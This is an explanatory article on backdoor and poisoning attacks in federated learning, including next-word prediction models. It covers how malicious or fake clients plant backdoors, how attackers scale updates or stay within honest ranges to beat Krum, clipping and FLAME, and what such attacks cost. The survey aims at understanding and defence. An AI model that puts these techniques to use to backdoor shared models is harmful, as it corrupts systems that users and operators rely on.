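# Backdoor attacks on federated learning with a large share of malicious clients

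## What is a backdoor attack on federated learning, and how is the share of attackers counted?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's weights. The server combines these changes into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues developed the method at Google with phones in mind and described it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). What people type is the best material for training a next-word predictor, but it includes passwords and private messages that few would want to upload.

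The server does not see how a client produced its change to the model, so an attacker who controls some clients can use them to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Most defences assume that malicious clients are a small minority. Experiments differ widely on how small that minority has to be, partly because they count attackers in different ways, so "ten percent of clients are malicious" can describe quite different attacks.

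### One round of federated averaging

The standard rule for combining the clients' work is federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues set out in the same paper. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random set $S$ of clients and sends them the current global weights $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ runs ordinary gradient descent on its own $d_k$ training examples, usually for a few passes, and ends up with slightly different weights. The difference between these weights and $w_t$ is the client's update, $u_k$. The server then moves the global model by the weighted average of the updates:

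$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S} \frac{d_k}{d_S}\, u_k$$

Here $d_S$ is the total number of examples that the chosen clients hold, so a client with more data has more influence. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$ with a newly chosen set of clients.

Suppose ten clients take part, each with 100 examples, and one of the model's weights is currently 1.00. Nine honest clients send an update of +0.10, and one malicious client sends −0.50. Each update counts for a tenth, so the average is (0.90 − 0.50) / 10 = 0.04, and the weight moves to 1.04 instead of the 1.10 it would have reached with ten honest clients. The attacker lowers the result by only 0.06 because its update is averaged with nine others. The same arithmetic applies to every weight in the model, and even the small digit-recognition network in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had about 1.7 million weights.

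### Three kinds of backdoor

*XMAM* (2022), a paper on detecting malicious updates, lists three typical backdoors in federated learning: trigger, semantic and edge-case.

In a backdoor with an added trigger, the attacker puts a mark on the input, such as a white square in the corner of an image, and the model gives the attacker's label to any image with that mark. The mark can also be a physical object. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a street-sign detector that works normally except that it reads a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit sign. In both cases, someone has to alter the input when the model is in use.

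A semantic backdoor responds to a feature that inputs already have, so nobody needs to tamper with the input, and ordinary users set off the backdoor without knowing it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a keyboard that suggests one particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is".

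Edge-case backdoors target inputs that a model would normally get right but that hardly anyone's data contains. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) had malicious clients train an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The classifier used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, which includes airplanes but none in Southwest's livery. Rarity helps the attacker because honest clients who hold correctly labelled examples train the backdoor out of the model. When the researchers gave honest clients some of the rare examples with the right labels, the attack weakened on all five tasks they tried, though it stayed fairly strong when honest clients held half of those examples.

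These kinds overlap. Nguyen and colleagues classify edge cases as semantic backdoors. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes malicious clients who use an image-editing model to put black sunglasses on people in their training photos. The sunglasses are an added trigger in the training data, but anyone can wear real ones in front of a camera.

### What the server can see, and where a client can cheat

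A company that trains a model on its own premises can search the training data for mislabelled images. In federated learning the data never reaches the server, so the server can inspect only the clients' updates. These updates leak information. McMahan and colleagues note that for a simple word-count model, the non-zero entries of an update can show exactly which words a user typed. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but nothing about any single one. This removes the signal that most server-side filters use, as Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *SoK*, a systematic review of backdoor attacks by several clients at once. A defence that compares individual updates therefore requires clients to give up some privacy.

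A malicious client can poison its data, for instance by relabelling striped cars as birds, and then train as the protocol prescribes. It can also alter the update itself, by changing the training procedure or the finished weights before sending them. Altering the update is much stronger against plain averaging, because nothing in the formula limits the size of $u_k$. The server divides the malicious client's update by ten, but the client can multiply it by ten beforehand. If the model has nearly finished training, the honest updates are close to zero and averaging produces almost exactly the attacker's model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who introduced this attack as model replacement, compared the two methods on a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients. To reach 50 percent success on the backdoor, an attacker who altered updates needed 8 clients, or 0.01 percent, while one who only poisoned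 data needed 400.

Those figures apply to a server with no defenses. Sun and colleagues found that capping the length of each update considerably limited known backdoor attacks, so later attackers rely less on large updates.

### Attack success rate and main-task accuracy

Experiments measure the attack success rate and main-task accuracy. The attack success rate is the percentage of backdoored inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Lian and colleagues count only inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target. Otherwise, if the target were "bird" and a tenth of the test images showed birds, a model with no backdoor would score about 10 percent. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

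The attacker needs a high attack success rate and high main-task accuracy, since nobody deploys a model that visibly fails at its job. A defender also wants high main-task accuracy but a low attack success rate, and either figure alone can mislead. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hammer and Anvil* that a server can remove any backdoor by resetting the weights to random values, but on a balanced ten-class task the resulting model is right only about 10 percent of the time. A report that a defence "reduced attack success to near zero" is therefore uninformative unless it also gives accuracy on clean inputs, both with and without an attack.

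Whether an attack counts as successful also depends on when it is measured. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even one round, because they reason that a security hole is dangerous even if it is patched later. Other researchers ask whether the backdoor persists after the malicious clients leave, but twelve of the nineteen attack studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed do not measure this.

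### Ten percent of what?

The most common figure in the literature is the malicious share, $m/n$, which is the number of malicious clients divided by the total number of clients. But only the clients that take part in a round affect the global model, so the per-round share, the malicious fraction of the clients chosen for one round, can be more informative. The two shares are equal when every client joins every round, as might happen in a small group of hospitals.

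When the server samples clients, the malicious share in a round can differ from the share among all clients. Lian and colleagues use a typical laboratory set-up of 100 clients, with ten chosen at random per round. If ten of the 100 are malicious, the number chosen in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution, because the server draws clients without replacement. The average is one, but about a third of rounds will contain no malicious clients, and about 6 percent will contain three or more, a per-round share of at least 30 percent.

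Some experimenters force the malicious clients into every round instead of sampling them. In one arm of their experiments, Lian and colleagues did this for 20 rounds with four malicious clients out of 100. Malicious clients were therefore 4 percent of all clients but 40 percent of the participants in each round. They compared this with 200 rounds of random sampling, in which the same four clients would be expected to send the same total number of updates (80), spread over more rounds.

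The third quantity is the share of the weight in the average. FedAvg weights clients by their number of examples, and the server generally relies on clients to report that number. Nguyen and colleagues warn that malicious clients can lie about it. In the example of ten clients above, if the malicious client claims 900 examples and the others truthfully report 100 each, that client holds half of the total weight, and the model's weight drops to 0.80 instead of rising to 1.04. A server can prevent this by weighting all clients equally, as Lian and colleagues did.

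| Situation | Share of all clients | Per-round share | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 malicious, ten chosen, one of them malicious, equal weights | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same federation in a round that happens to draw three | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 of 100 malicious, all four forced into a round of ten, equal weights | 4% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 of 10 malicious, all take part, the malicious one claims nine times the data | 10% | 10% | 50% |

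Published results often don't make clear which row applies. Most of the studies in Lian and colleagues' review report only the malicious share of all clients. Lian and colleagues also examined fifteen peer-reviewed papers that use one well-known multi-client attack as a test, and eight of these don't make clear whether the malicious clients were sampled or forced into rounds. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark built to standardise such tests, likewise says that fair comparison had been hard because set-ups differed.

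### Honest clients differ too

Experiments also vary in how much the honest clients' data differs. If one person photographs dogs and another photographs food, their updates change the model in different ways, even though neither person means any harm. Researchers call such data heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Malicious updates are harder to detect when honest updates already differ from one another.

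To simulate heterogeneous client data, experimenters usually split a standard dataset using the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random mixtures of classes, such as 60 percent ships, 30 percent cats and 10 percent frogs. Its parameter α controls how uneven the mixtures are. When α is very large, every client has the same mixture, and as α approaches zero, each client holds a single class. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used this method to split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with 500 images each. They found that heterogeneity lowers accuracy even without an attacker. In their most skewed settings, plain FedAvg reached 30.1 percent accuracy, and a modified averaging rule raised this to 76.9 percent.

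Several attack papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and by Lian and colleagues, use α = 0.5, but this value does not always mean the same degree of heterogeneity. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, whereas *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which treats 0.5 as severe heterogeneity, applies the full α to each class. With ten classes, 0.5 on the second scale equals 5 on the first. If clients were identical, two random images from one client would belong to the same class 10 percent of the time. With α = 0.5, this rises to about 25 percent on the second scale and about 70 percent on Hsu and colleagues' scale. Wang and colleagues instead split each class across the clients, so clients also have different amounts of data and therefore, under FedAvg, different weights in the average.

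### Defences, and attackers who know about them

Fenaux and colleagues sort defences into three families. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits how far a few updates can move the global model. Outlier detection discards updates that differ sharply from the rest. Removal cleans the model after aggregation, often by training it further on trusted data, a small clean dataset that the server holds.

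How well an attack performs depends on what the attacker knows. A fixed attack runs the same way whatever the server does. In an adaptive attack, the designer knows the defence and shapes the malicious updates to get past it. Sun and colleagues, for example, let their attacker know the maximum update length the server would accept, so its updates could always stay just under that limit. Fenaux and colleagues let theirs know much more: the aggregation rule, its settings, and every honest update of the round before it sends its own.

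They defend this choice by analogy with cryptography, where a scheme that withstands an almost all-knowing opponent will also withstand a realistic one. But a defence that fails against such an attacker might still hold against one who cannot read the honest clients' updates, which is the normal situation. When a defence is tested against a fixed attack, the malicious share it survives is best read as an upper estimate of the share it can withstand. Nguyen and colleagues judge that most existing defences work only against well-known attacks, and that an adversary who knows about these defences can get around them.

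## Could an attacker really control ten percent of the clients?

Whether an attacker could realistically control ten percent of the clients depends on how many clients there are and how hard it is to take one over or create a fake one. In a group of ten hospitals, the attacker would need one hospital. In a network of five million phones, the attacker would need 500,000 devices.

In cross-device federated learning, the clients are devices such as phones. There are thousands to billions of them, and the server picks only a small fraction for each round. Google's keyboard app Gboard is an example. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations such as banks or hospitals. There are between two and about 100 of them, and all take part in every round. These ranges come from *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), which argues that most research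 on attacks assumes far more malicious clients than a real attacker could control. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which runs Gboard.

### The argument that ten percent is unrealistic

According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the leading papers on attacks let the attacker compromise up to 25 percent of clients, and papers on defences assume up to 50 percent. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25 percent would be 250 million Android phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1 percent realistic for an attacker who only poisons data, and at most 0.01 percent for one who alters updates. The second limit is lower because the attacker has to break into the software on each device. Even 0.01 percent of Gboard's clients would be 100,000 phones. Both limits are expert estimates based on surveys and on discussions among specialists, not measurements from a running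 system.

The main obstacle is cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and disable their protections, but ten percent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 billion. Renting a botnet, a network of devices that criminals already control, or hiding malicious code in a popular app might be cheaper. In each case the attacker must also stay hidden from anti-malware software and Google's checks on Android devices, and may need to pay engineers to keep up with changes to the training code. Someone with that much access to people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. The paper accepts that an insider at the company behind the app might reach a double-digit share, but says such a person could probably control the server too, in which case no defence that runs on the server would help.

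They then tested attacks at the shares they consider realistic. One of their datasets was FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, which they split among 34,000 simulated clients. The server chose 50 clients per round. At 0.01 percent, only three or four clients are malicious, and the server picks one of them about once in 200 rounds. The paper is inconsistent about how much damage the attacks did under plain averaging. Its introduction reports that data poisoning at 0.1 percent lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points and that altered updates at 0.01 percent lowered it by 10, but the results section gives about 5 and 2 points, respectively. With robust aggregation, or with a cap on the length of updates, the loss was at most 1 point on all three datasets.

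Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that simple defences that need little computation are enough for real systems. However, they studied only attacks meant to make the model less accurate on all inputs, not backdoors, which need fewer malicious clients. They note in an appendix that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor in a system with state-of-the-art defences, while mislabelling meant to lower overall accuracy has no effect even on an undefended system.

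In the word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a backdoor that worked half the time needed altered updates from only 0.01 percent of the clients, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. A cap on update length would have weakened that attack, but Shejwalkar and colleagues report that deployed applications used only plain averaging in 2021. Their cost argument makes it implausible that anyone controls ten percent of Gboard's phones, but a much smaller share could still do harm.

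### Ten hospitals

The argument for organisations is that even one is hard to compromise. To alter updates, an attacker would have to break into a hospital's systems and stay there throughout the training. Hospitals and banks have professional staff to maintain their software. They also sign contracts with the other members, so a member that cheats risks a lawsuit. An outsider who breaks in risks prosecution. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that large organisations suffer data breaches, but argue that these are short and that the intruders steal information without changing the infrastructure.

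They therefore consider altered updates impractical in cross-silo systems and test only data poisoning, in which some patients or customers supply bad data to an otherwise honest organisation. With 50 simulated organisations, the poisoning did not affect overall accuracy, even under plain averaging. Concentrating the bad data in a few organisations did not change this result, because the many honest organisations outweighed the poisoned ones.

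An attacker who compromises one organisation in a group of 50 controls only 2 percent of the clients. In a group of ten hospitals, the smallest share an attacker can control is ten percent, and a second hospital makes it 20 percent. Shares that look unrealistically large for Gboard are therefore the only ones possible in a small consortium. The remaining question is whether anyone has the motive and the skill to get into a hospital and stay there.

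### Inventing clients instead of hijacking them

An attacker could also register fake participants instead of taking over real ones. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that real systems already keep fake clients out. They argue that if an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, the operator should fix its device checks before it uses federated learning at all. That advice is sensible, but operators may not have followed it. Their paper itself cites a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019.

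Some federated systems let participants join and leave freely, according to the survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024). The survey also describes an early experiment in which two fake clients were enough to make a model read handwritten 1s as 7s. *MPAF* (2022) explains that fake clients are cheap because an attacker can run many simulated Android phones on one computer with free software. Since these phones aren't real, the attacker doesn't have to evade anti-malware programs or avoid being noticed by an owner.

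*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) estimates the price of hijacking real clients and of creating fake ones. It observes that some papers assume the attacker hijacks less than 1 percent of real clients, as might happen with Gboard, while others assume that fake clients make up more than 10 percent, as might happen in an app that relies on third-party code. *CARVY-FL* (2026), a paper on a voting-based defence, describes the same two sources of malicious clients.

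Their main cost example is a network of cameras or routers, many of which already belong to botnets. They assume that controlling one device costs $1 and that 1 percent of the devices run the application under attack. A fake client then costs $1, since the attacker can install the application on any device. A compromised client costs $100, because the attacker must buy control of 100 devices to find one that already runs the application and holds real data.

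The number of clients the attacker needs also differs slightly between the two routes. A compromised client replaces an honest one, so 5 percent of 3,400 clients is 170. Fake clients make the whole group larger. With $N$ honest clients, an attacker who wants a malicious share $s$ needs

$$f = \frac{s}{1-s}\,N$$

fake ones. For 5 percent of a group with 3,400 honest clients, this gives 179. The attacker therefore pays $179 for fake clients or $17,000 for compromised ones.

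Mozaffari and colleagues also tested a mixed attack, in which the attacker hijacks a few real clients and uses their data to generate realistic synthetic data for the fake clients. The table gives the costs on FEMNIST and the loss of overall accuracy in percentage points. The server combined the updates by taking their median instead of their average. Accuracy without an attack was 84.3 percent.

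| Malicious share | Fake clients only | Four compromised clients, the rest fake | Compromised clients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $179, loss of 1.0 | $400, loss of 2.2 | $17,000, loss of 2.4 |
| 10% | $378, loss of 2.5 | $400, loss of 4.7 | $34,000, loss of 6.0 |
| 20% | $850, loss of 5.8 | $849, loss of 10.7 | $68,000, loss of 14.4 |
| 30% | $1,458, loss of 9.9 | $1,456, loss of 21.8 | $102,000, loss of 32.0 |

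### How far to trust the prices

The dollar amounts depend on two assumptions. The first is the price of $1, for which Mozaffari and colleagues give no source. The second is that 1 percent of devices run the application, which accounts for the entire hundredfold gap between fake and compromised clients. If half of them did, a compromised client would cost $2, and 170 of them would cost $340. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the engineers whom Shejwalkar and colleagues expect an attacker to need. But $1 may be too much for a fake client if the attacker can run dozens of them on one computer.

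The cost of the attack depends at least as much on the size of the federation as on the price per client. At $1 each, enough fake clients to make up ten percent of a network with a billion honest phones would cost about $111 million. The $378 attack is cheap largely because its federation has only 3,400 honest clients.

A client costs the same whatever updates it sends, so these prices also apply to backdoor attacks. The accuracy losses don't apply to backdoors, because Mozaffari and colleagues and Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks on overall accuracy.

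Cheap clients can be less useful to an attacker than expensive ones. Fake clients with no real data send updates that look unlike honest ones, and some defences can filter these out. Mozaffari and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 honest clients and enough fakes to make up 10 percent of the total. Accuracy fell by 27 points under the median but by only 1.3 points under Multi-Krum, a rule that averages only updates that lie close to one another. When the attacker hijacked a single real client and used its data to equip 110 fakes, the loss under Multi-Krum rose to 35 points. Mozaffari and colleagues price that attack at $111. The server in this test was even given the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real operator would have to guess.

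A backdoor attacker may not need to hijack clients. Mozaffari and colleagues point out that good public data would serve the same purpose, and such data isn't hard to find for common tasks such as recognising street signs. Private records, such as hospital scans from a particular population, are harder to imitate.

### What makes clients more expensive

An operator can make fake clients more expensive by requiring device attestation, in which trusted hardware or software on the device produces a signed report. The server can use this report to reject simulated phones and phones with altered software. If attestation works and each additional client has to be a real phone at $25, the price that Shejwalkar and colleagues give, the 378 fake clients that make up ten percent in the table would cost $9,450. That is 25 times as much as without attestation, but still within reach of a determined attacker.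 The phones would also have to run the official software, so the attacker could poison their data but could not easily alter their updates.

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) proposes a stricter check: clients must prove that they trained as the server prescribed. In each round, the server sends every client a fresh random number. A protected part of the client's processor records how the training program ran and returns a signed report containing that number, so the client cannot reuse an old report. The server accepts the update only if the report matches the prescribed training. This is a research design, and it addresses altered updates better than poisoned data, because a client that follows the prescribed procedure on mislabelled photos would presumably pass.

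Identity checks tie each client to a person or an organisation. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes admitting only clients with a verified identity, to stop Sybil attacks on systems that train on health records. This makes it harder for one attacker to appear as 50 clinics, but it doesn't stop an intruder who controls a real hospital's systems, since that hospital has a valid identity.

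Limits on registration slow the attacker down. If an operator admits at most 50 new clients a day, an attacker needs at least eight days to register 378 fake ones, and a sudden run of registrations becomes easier to notice. The limit also keeps out honest newcomers, so it suits a network of stable size better than an app trying to grow.

### What happens in deployed systems

Mozaffari and colleagues accept that large numbers of fake clients could not get into Gboard or Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but they rely for this on Shejwalkar and colleagues, who assume protection against fakes. Neither paper documents how any particular system admits clients or reports a backdoor attack on a deployed system. Both groups ran their attacks only in simulations on public datasets because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues note, the data in real federated systems is proprietary. Their estimates of what an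 attacker could control are therefore based on reasoning about costs, with no record of past incidents to check them against.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) repeats the complaint about unrealistic shares. It argues that earlier attacks need 20 to 50 percent of the clients to stay effective, and that such assumptions misrepresent the danger in practice. *XFED* (2026), a paper on attacks against overall accuracy, still tests malicious shares of up to 30 percent in a simulated network of 10,000 devices, so the attacker would control up to 3,000 devices.

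Backdoor benchmarks make similar choices. *BackFed* criticises other studies for assumptions that do not hold in real deployments, yet it gives its own attacker 10 percent of all clients. Its image-recognition task has 100 clients, so the attacker controls ten, about as many as a small consortium might face. The task with the most clients, sentiment analysis, has 660,120 users, and the attacker would have to control about 66,000 of them.

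## Why do most defences need attackers to be a minority?

Most defences assess each update by comparing it with the others from the same round, so they depend on honest clients outnumbering malicious ones. Fenaux and colleagues call an honest majority a common assumption in the field. The assumption is hard to avoid because, if clients are evenly split, comparing their updates isn't enough to identify which half is malicious.

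Suppose ten clients train a model with a single weight. Five clients send an update of +0.10 and the other five send −0.50. Either group could be the honest one. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule that uses only those numbers gives the same result in both. The best compromise is −0.20, which is wrong by 0.30 whichever group is honest. If the second group sends −500 instead, every possible result is wrong by at least 250 in at least one of the two cases.

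When half the clients are malicious, no rule that only compares updates can keep its error within a fixed limit. The malicious share at which a rule loses this guarantee is its breakdown point, which can't be higher than one half for these rules. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that, with $m$ malicious clients out of $n$, a rule can be robust only if $n > 2m$. A server with other information, such as trusted data, may be able to tell which half is honest.

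### The median and the trimmed mean

A single client can control the result of a plain average, as in the model-replacement attack described earlier. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) for every rule that adds up the updates with fixed, non-zero weights. Their attackers are Byzantine, meaning they can send anything, and they know the aggregation rule and the honest updates.

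The simplest alternative is the coordinate-wise median. For each weight in the model, the server sorts the values the clients sent and takes the middle one, or the average of the two middle ones if the number of clients is even. If fewer than half the clients are malicious, the median always lies between the lowest and the highest honest value, however extreme the malicious values are.

For the trimmed mean, the server also sorts the values for each weight, but drops a fixed fraction β from each end and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved error limits for both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Their result for the trimmed mean requires β to be at least the malicious share and less than one half. If the server trims 10 percent from each end but 30 percent of the clients are malicious, two thirds of the attackers can remain in the average. Unlike the median,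 the trimmed mean therefore requires the server to set an upper limit on the malicious share, and the server discards honest clients' values needlessly if that limit is too high.

Both rules work well against a few clumsy attackers. Yin and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier on 40 simulated machines, 5 percent of which used systematically wrong labels. With plain averaging, the attack reduced accuracy from 88.0 to 76.8 percent. Accuracy under attack was 87.2 percent with the median and 86.9 percent with the trimmed mean. The attack did not plant a backdoor.

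### Krum

The median deals with each weight separately. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates and keeps only one of them.

They first considered choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two attackers can defeat that rule. One sends a very distant update, which drags the centre of all the updates away from the honest ones, and the other sends an update at the new centre. Another idea was to examine every possible group of $n - m$ updates and find the tightest, but with 100 clients and ten attackers there are about 17 trillion such groups. Krum is a cheaper compromise:

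1. The server measures the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the $n - m - 2$ smallest of these distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score to the model and discards the rest.

Ignoring the most distant updates prevents the two-attacker trick. The proof requires $n > 2m + 2$, which allows at most three attackers among 10 clients or eight among 20. This limit is needed because an attacker and its accomplices can all send the same update, which makes the distances between them zero. The score has to include more neighbours than an attacker has accomplices, so that some neighbours must be honest and an attacker far from the honest clients gets a high score.

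Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the condition could be relaxed. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a version that counts one more neighbour in each score, and its guarantee holds whenever malicious clients are a minority.

Krum also needs the honest updates to agree closely. In each round, honest clients' updates scatter around an ideal update, the one they would send if they had unlimited data. For ten clients, one of them an attacker, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the typical scatter to be less than about a fifth of the ideal update's length. If three of the ten are attackers, it must be less than about a ninth. The ideal update becomes very short late in training, so the condition eventually fails, and they acknowledge that attackers can then use the scatter to bias the result.

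### One example under four rules

The following table is an arithmetic example with ten clients who each send one number. The nine honest updates in the first row are 0.04, 0.07, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14. In the rows with three attackers, the two clients who sent 0.10 are also malicious, and with five attackers, so are the clients who sent 0.07 and 0.13. The honest average is 0.10 in every row. The server prepares for three attackers, the most Krum allows, by trimming three values from each end and counting five neighbours in each Krum score.

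| Attackers | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, sending −0.50 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Three, sending −0.50 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Five, sending −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| Three, sending 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

With three attackers at −0.50, the average has the wrong sign, but the other rules stay close to 0.10. The median is 0.08, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, 0.07 and 0.09. Krum selects the client that sent 0.11, which has the lowest score, 0.0034. Each attacker scores about 0.96, because two of its five nearest neighbours are attackers at zero distance and three are honest clients at least 0.54 away.

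With five attackers, all four rules fail. Each attacker's nearest neighbours now include four other attackers and only one honest client, which gives it a Krum score of 0.29. The best honest score is 0.32, and Krum selects the lowest, so it picks an attacker. When the two groups are equally large, Krum tends to select from the one whose updates are closer together, and attackers can reduce the distances within their group to zero by sending identical updates.

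In the last row, three attackers send 0.05, which is well inside the range of the honest clients' updates. Their Krum score is 0.0021, lower than any honest client's, so the server applies their update and the model moves half as far as it should. Krum does worse here than the plain average, although the number of attackers is within its stated limit.

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports the same weakness in a training run with ten clients, one of them malicious. The server used Krum, which selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. The model learned the attacker's behaviour and still performed well on its main task.

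### Clipping and FLAME

Norm clipping limits the length of each update. If the limit is $S$ and an update is longer than that, the server shrinks it to length $S$ without changing its direction:

$$u_k \leftarrow u_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert u_k \rVert}\right)$$

This rule requires no assumption about the number of attackers, but its protection weakens steadily as that number grows. With equal weights, $m$ attackers can move the average by up to $mS/n$ per round. In the example above, a limit of 0.15 leaves the honest updates unchanged and shrinks each attacker's update from −0.50 to −0.15. The average is then 0.075 with one attacker, 0.025 with three and −0.025 with five.

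Choosing $S$ is difficult. If it is too high, attackers can scale their updates up to the limit, and if it is too low, the server cuts down honest updates and the model learns less. Honest updates also get shorter during training, so a fixed limit that suits the first rounds is too high later.

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger et al., 2021) combines clipping with a filter and random noise. The server first measures the angle between every pair of updates, which attackers can't change by scaling their updates. A clustering algorithm then looks for a group of updates that point in similar directions and come from more than half the clients. The server discards all updates outside this group.

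Next, the server clips the remaining updates at the median length of all the updates, including those it has just discarded. As long as attackers are a minority, this median lies within the range of honest lengths, and it falls as the honest updates get shorter. Finally, the server averages the clipped updates and adds random noise in proportion to the clipping limit, to weaken any remaining backdoor. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues prove how much noise is enough only for linear models, and rely on experiments for neural networks.

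The filter and the clipping limit both depend on most clients being honest. When Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 25 to 60 percent, FLAME removed the backdoor only when that share was below 50 percent.

Attackers can mislead the filter with fewer clients than that, because honest clients with similar updates count towards the majority too. In another test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each mixed a different amount of poisoned data into its training set so that some updates would fall between the clearly malicious and the honest ones. The filter discarded only honest updates, and only a third of the updates it accepted were honest. These rates imply that the server kept all 80 attackers and about 40 honest clients, so filtering raised the malicious share from 40 to about 67 percent.

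The backdoor worked every time against the filter alone, but never against the complete defence. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues explain that malicious updates close to honest ones have less effect, so the noise can mask them. In this test, clipping and noise provided the protection, and the filter made matters worse.

### FoolsGold distrusts agreement

Krum and FLAME treat agreement between clients as a sign of honesty. FoolsGold, the defence proposed in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018), treats it as a sign of an attack. It is meant for attackers who create many fake clients. These clients all work towards the same goal, so their updates should resemble one another more than those of honest clients, who each have different data.

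In FoolsGold, the server compares the directions of clients' updates across current and past rounds, then reduces the influence of clients whose updates repeatedly point the same way. FoolsGold sets no limit on the number of attackers, and adding more identical fake clients only gives the server more similar updates to find. It avoids the symmetry argument by also assuming that malicious clients' updates are more alike than honest clients' updates.

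FoolsGold distrusts clients whose updates resemble one another, so it depends on honest clients having different data. In a comparison by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, it stopped a backdoor in a word-prediction task where each client had a different Reddit user's posts. It failed completely on CIFAR-10, where they had distributed the images among clients largely at random. FoolsGold also can't identify a single attacker by similarity, because there are no other attackers sending similar updates.

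Fung and colleagues also require that at least one honest client have examples of each class and that the server see every individual update, which rules out secure aggregation. They leave oversized updates to other defences. The comparisons also take a lot of computation in large federations. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, so 1,000 clients require about 500,000.

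Attackers can be a minority of all clients and still outnumber the honest clients that hold the data they target. This happens in the attack mentioned earlier, in which two fake clients make a model read 1s as 7s. In Fung and colleagues' version, each of ten honest clients held the images of one digit, so the two attackers outnumbered the only honest client with 1s. The attack succeeded on 96.2 percent of 1s. Such differences between clients lower the share of attackers that defences can tolerate.

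### Harm begins well below one half

A breakdown point is the share of malicious clients at which the error can become unlimited. Below that share, attackers can still cause a limited error, and its size is easy to calculate for the median.

The following figures are arithmetic, not experimental results. Suppose the honest values for one weight follow a normal distribution, and a malicious share $s$ of the clients all send higher values. Half of all the values must lie below the median, and all of these are honest. Honest clients make up $1 - s$ of the total, so the median moves to the honest quantile

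$$q = \frac{0.5}{1 - s}$$

With no attackers, $q$ is 0.5, the middle of the honest values. At a malicious share of 10 percent, $q$ is 0.556, which corresponds to a value 0.14 standard deviations above the honest mean. The shift grows to 0.32 standard deviations at 20 percent, 0.57 at 30 percent and 0.97 at 40 percent.

For comparison, a plain average of 100 honest clients has a sampling error of 0.1 standard deviations, because each client holds only a sample of the possible data. Attackers who make up ten percent of the clients therefore shift the median by more than this typical error. They can also keep pushing in the same direction, while sampling error changes direction from round to round.

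Attackers don't need conspicuous values to shift the median. If they make up 10 percent of clients, any value beyond the shifted median has the same effect as an extreme one, so they could all send a value 0.2 standard deviations above the honest mean. About 42 percent of honest clients would send something higher.

### Why small shifts add up

A shift of 0.14 standard deviations in one weight would hardly matter, but a neural network has millions of weights and attackers can shift all of them. Whether a trigger works depends on the combined effect of these shifts.

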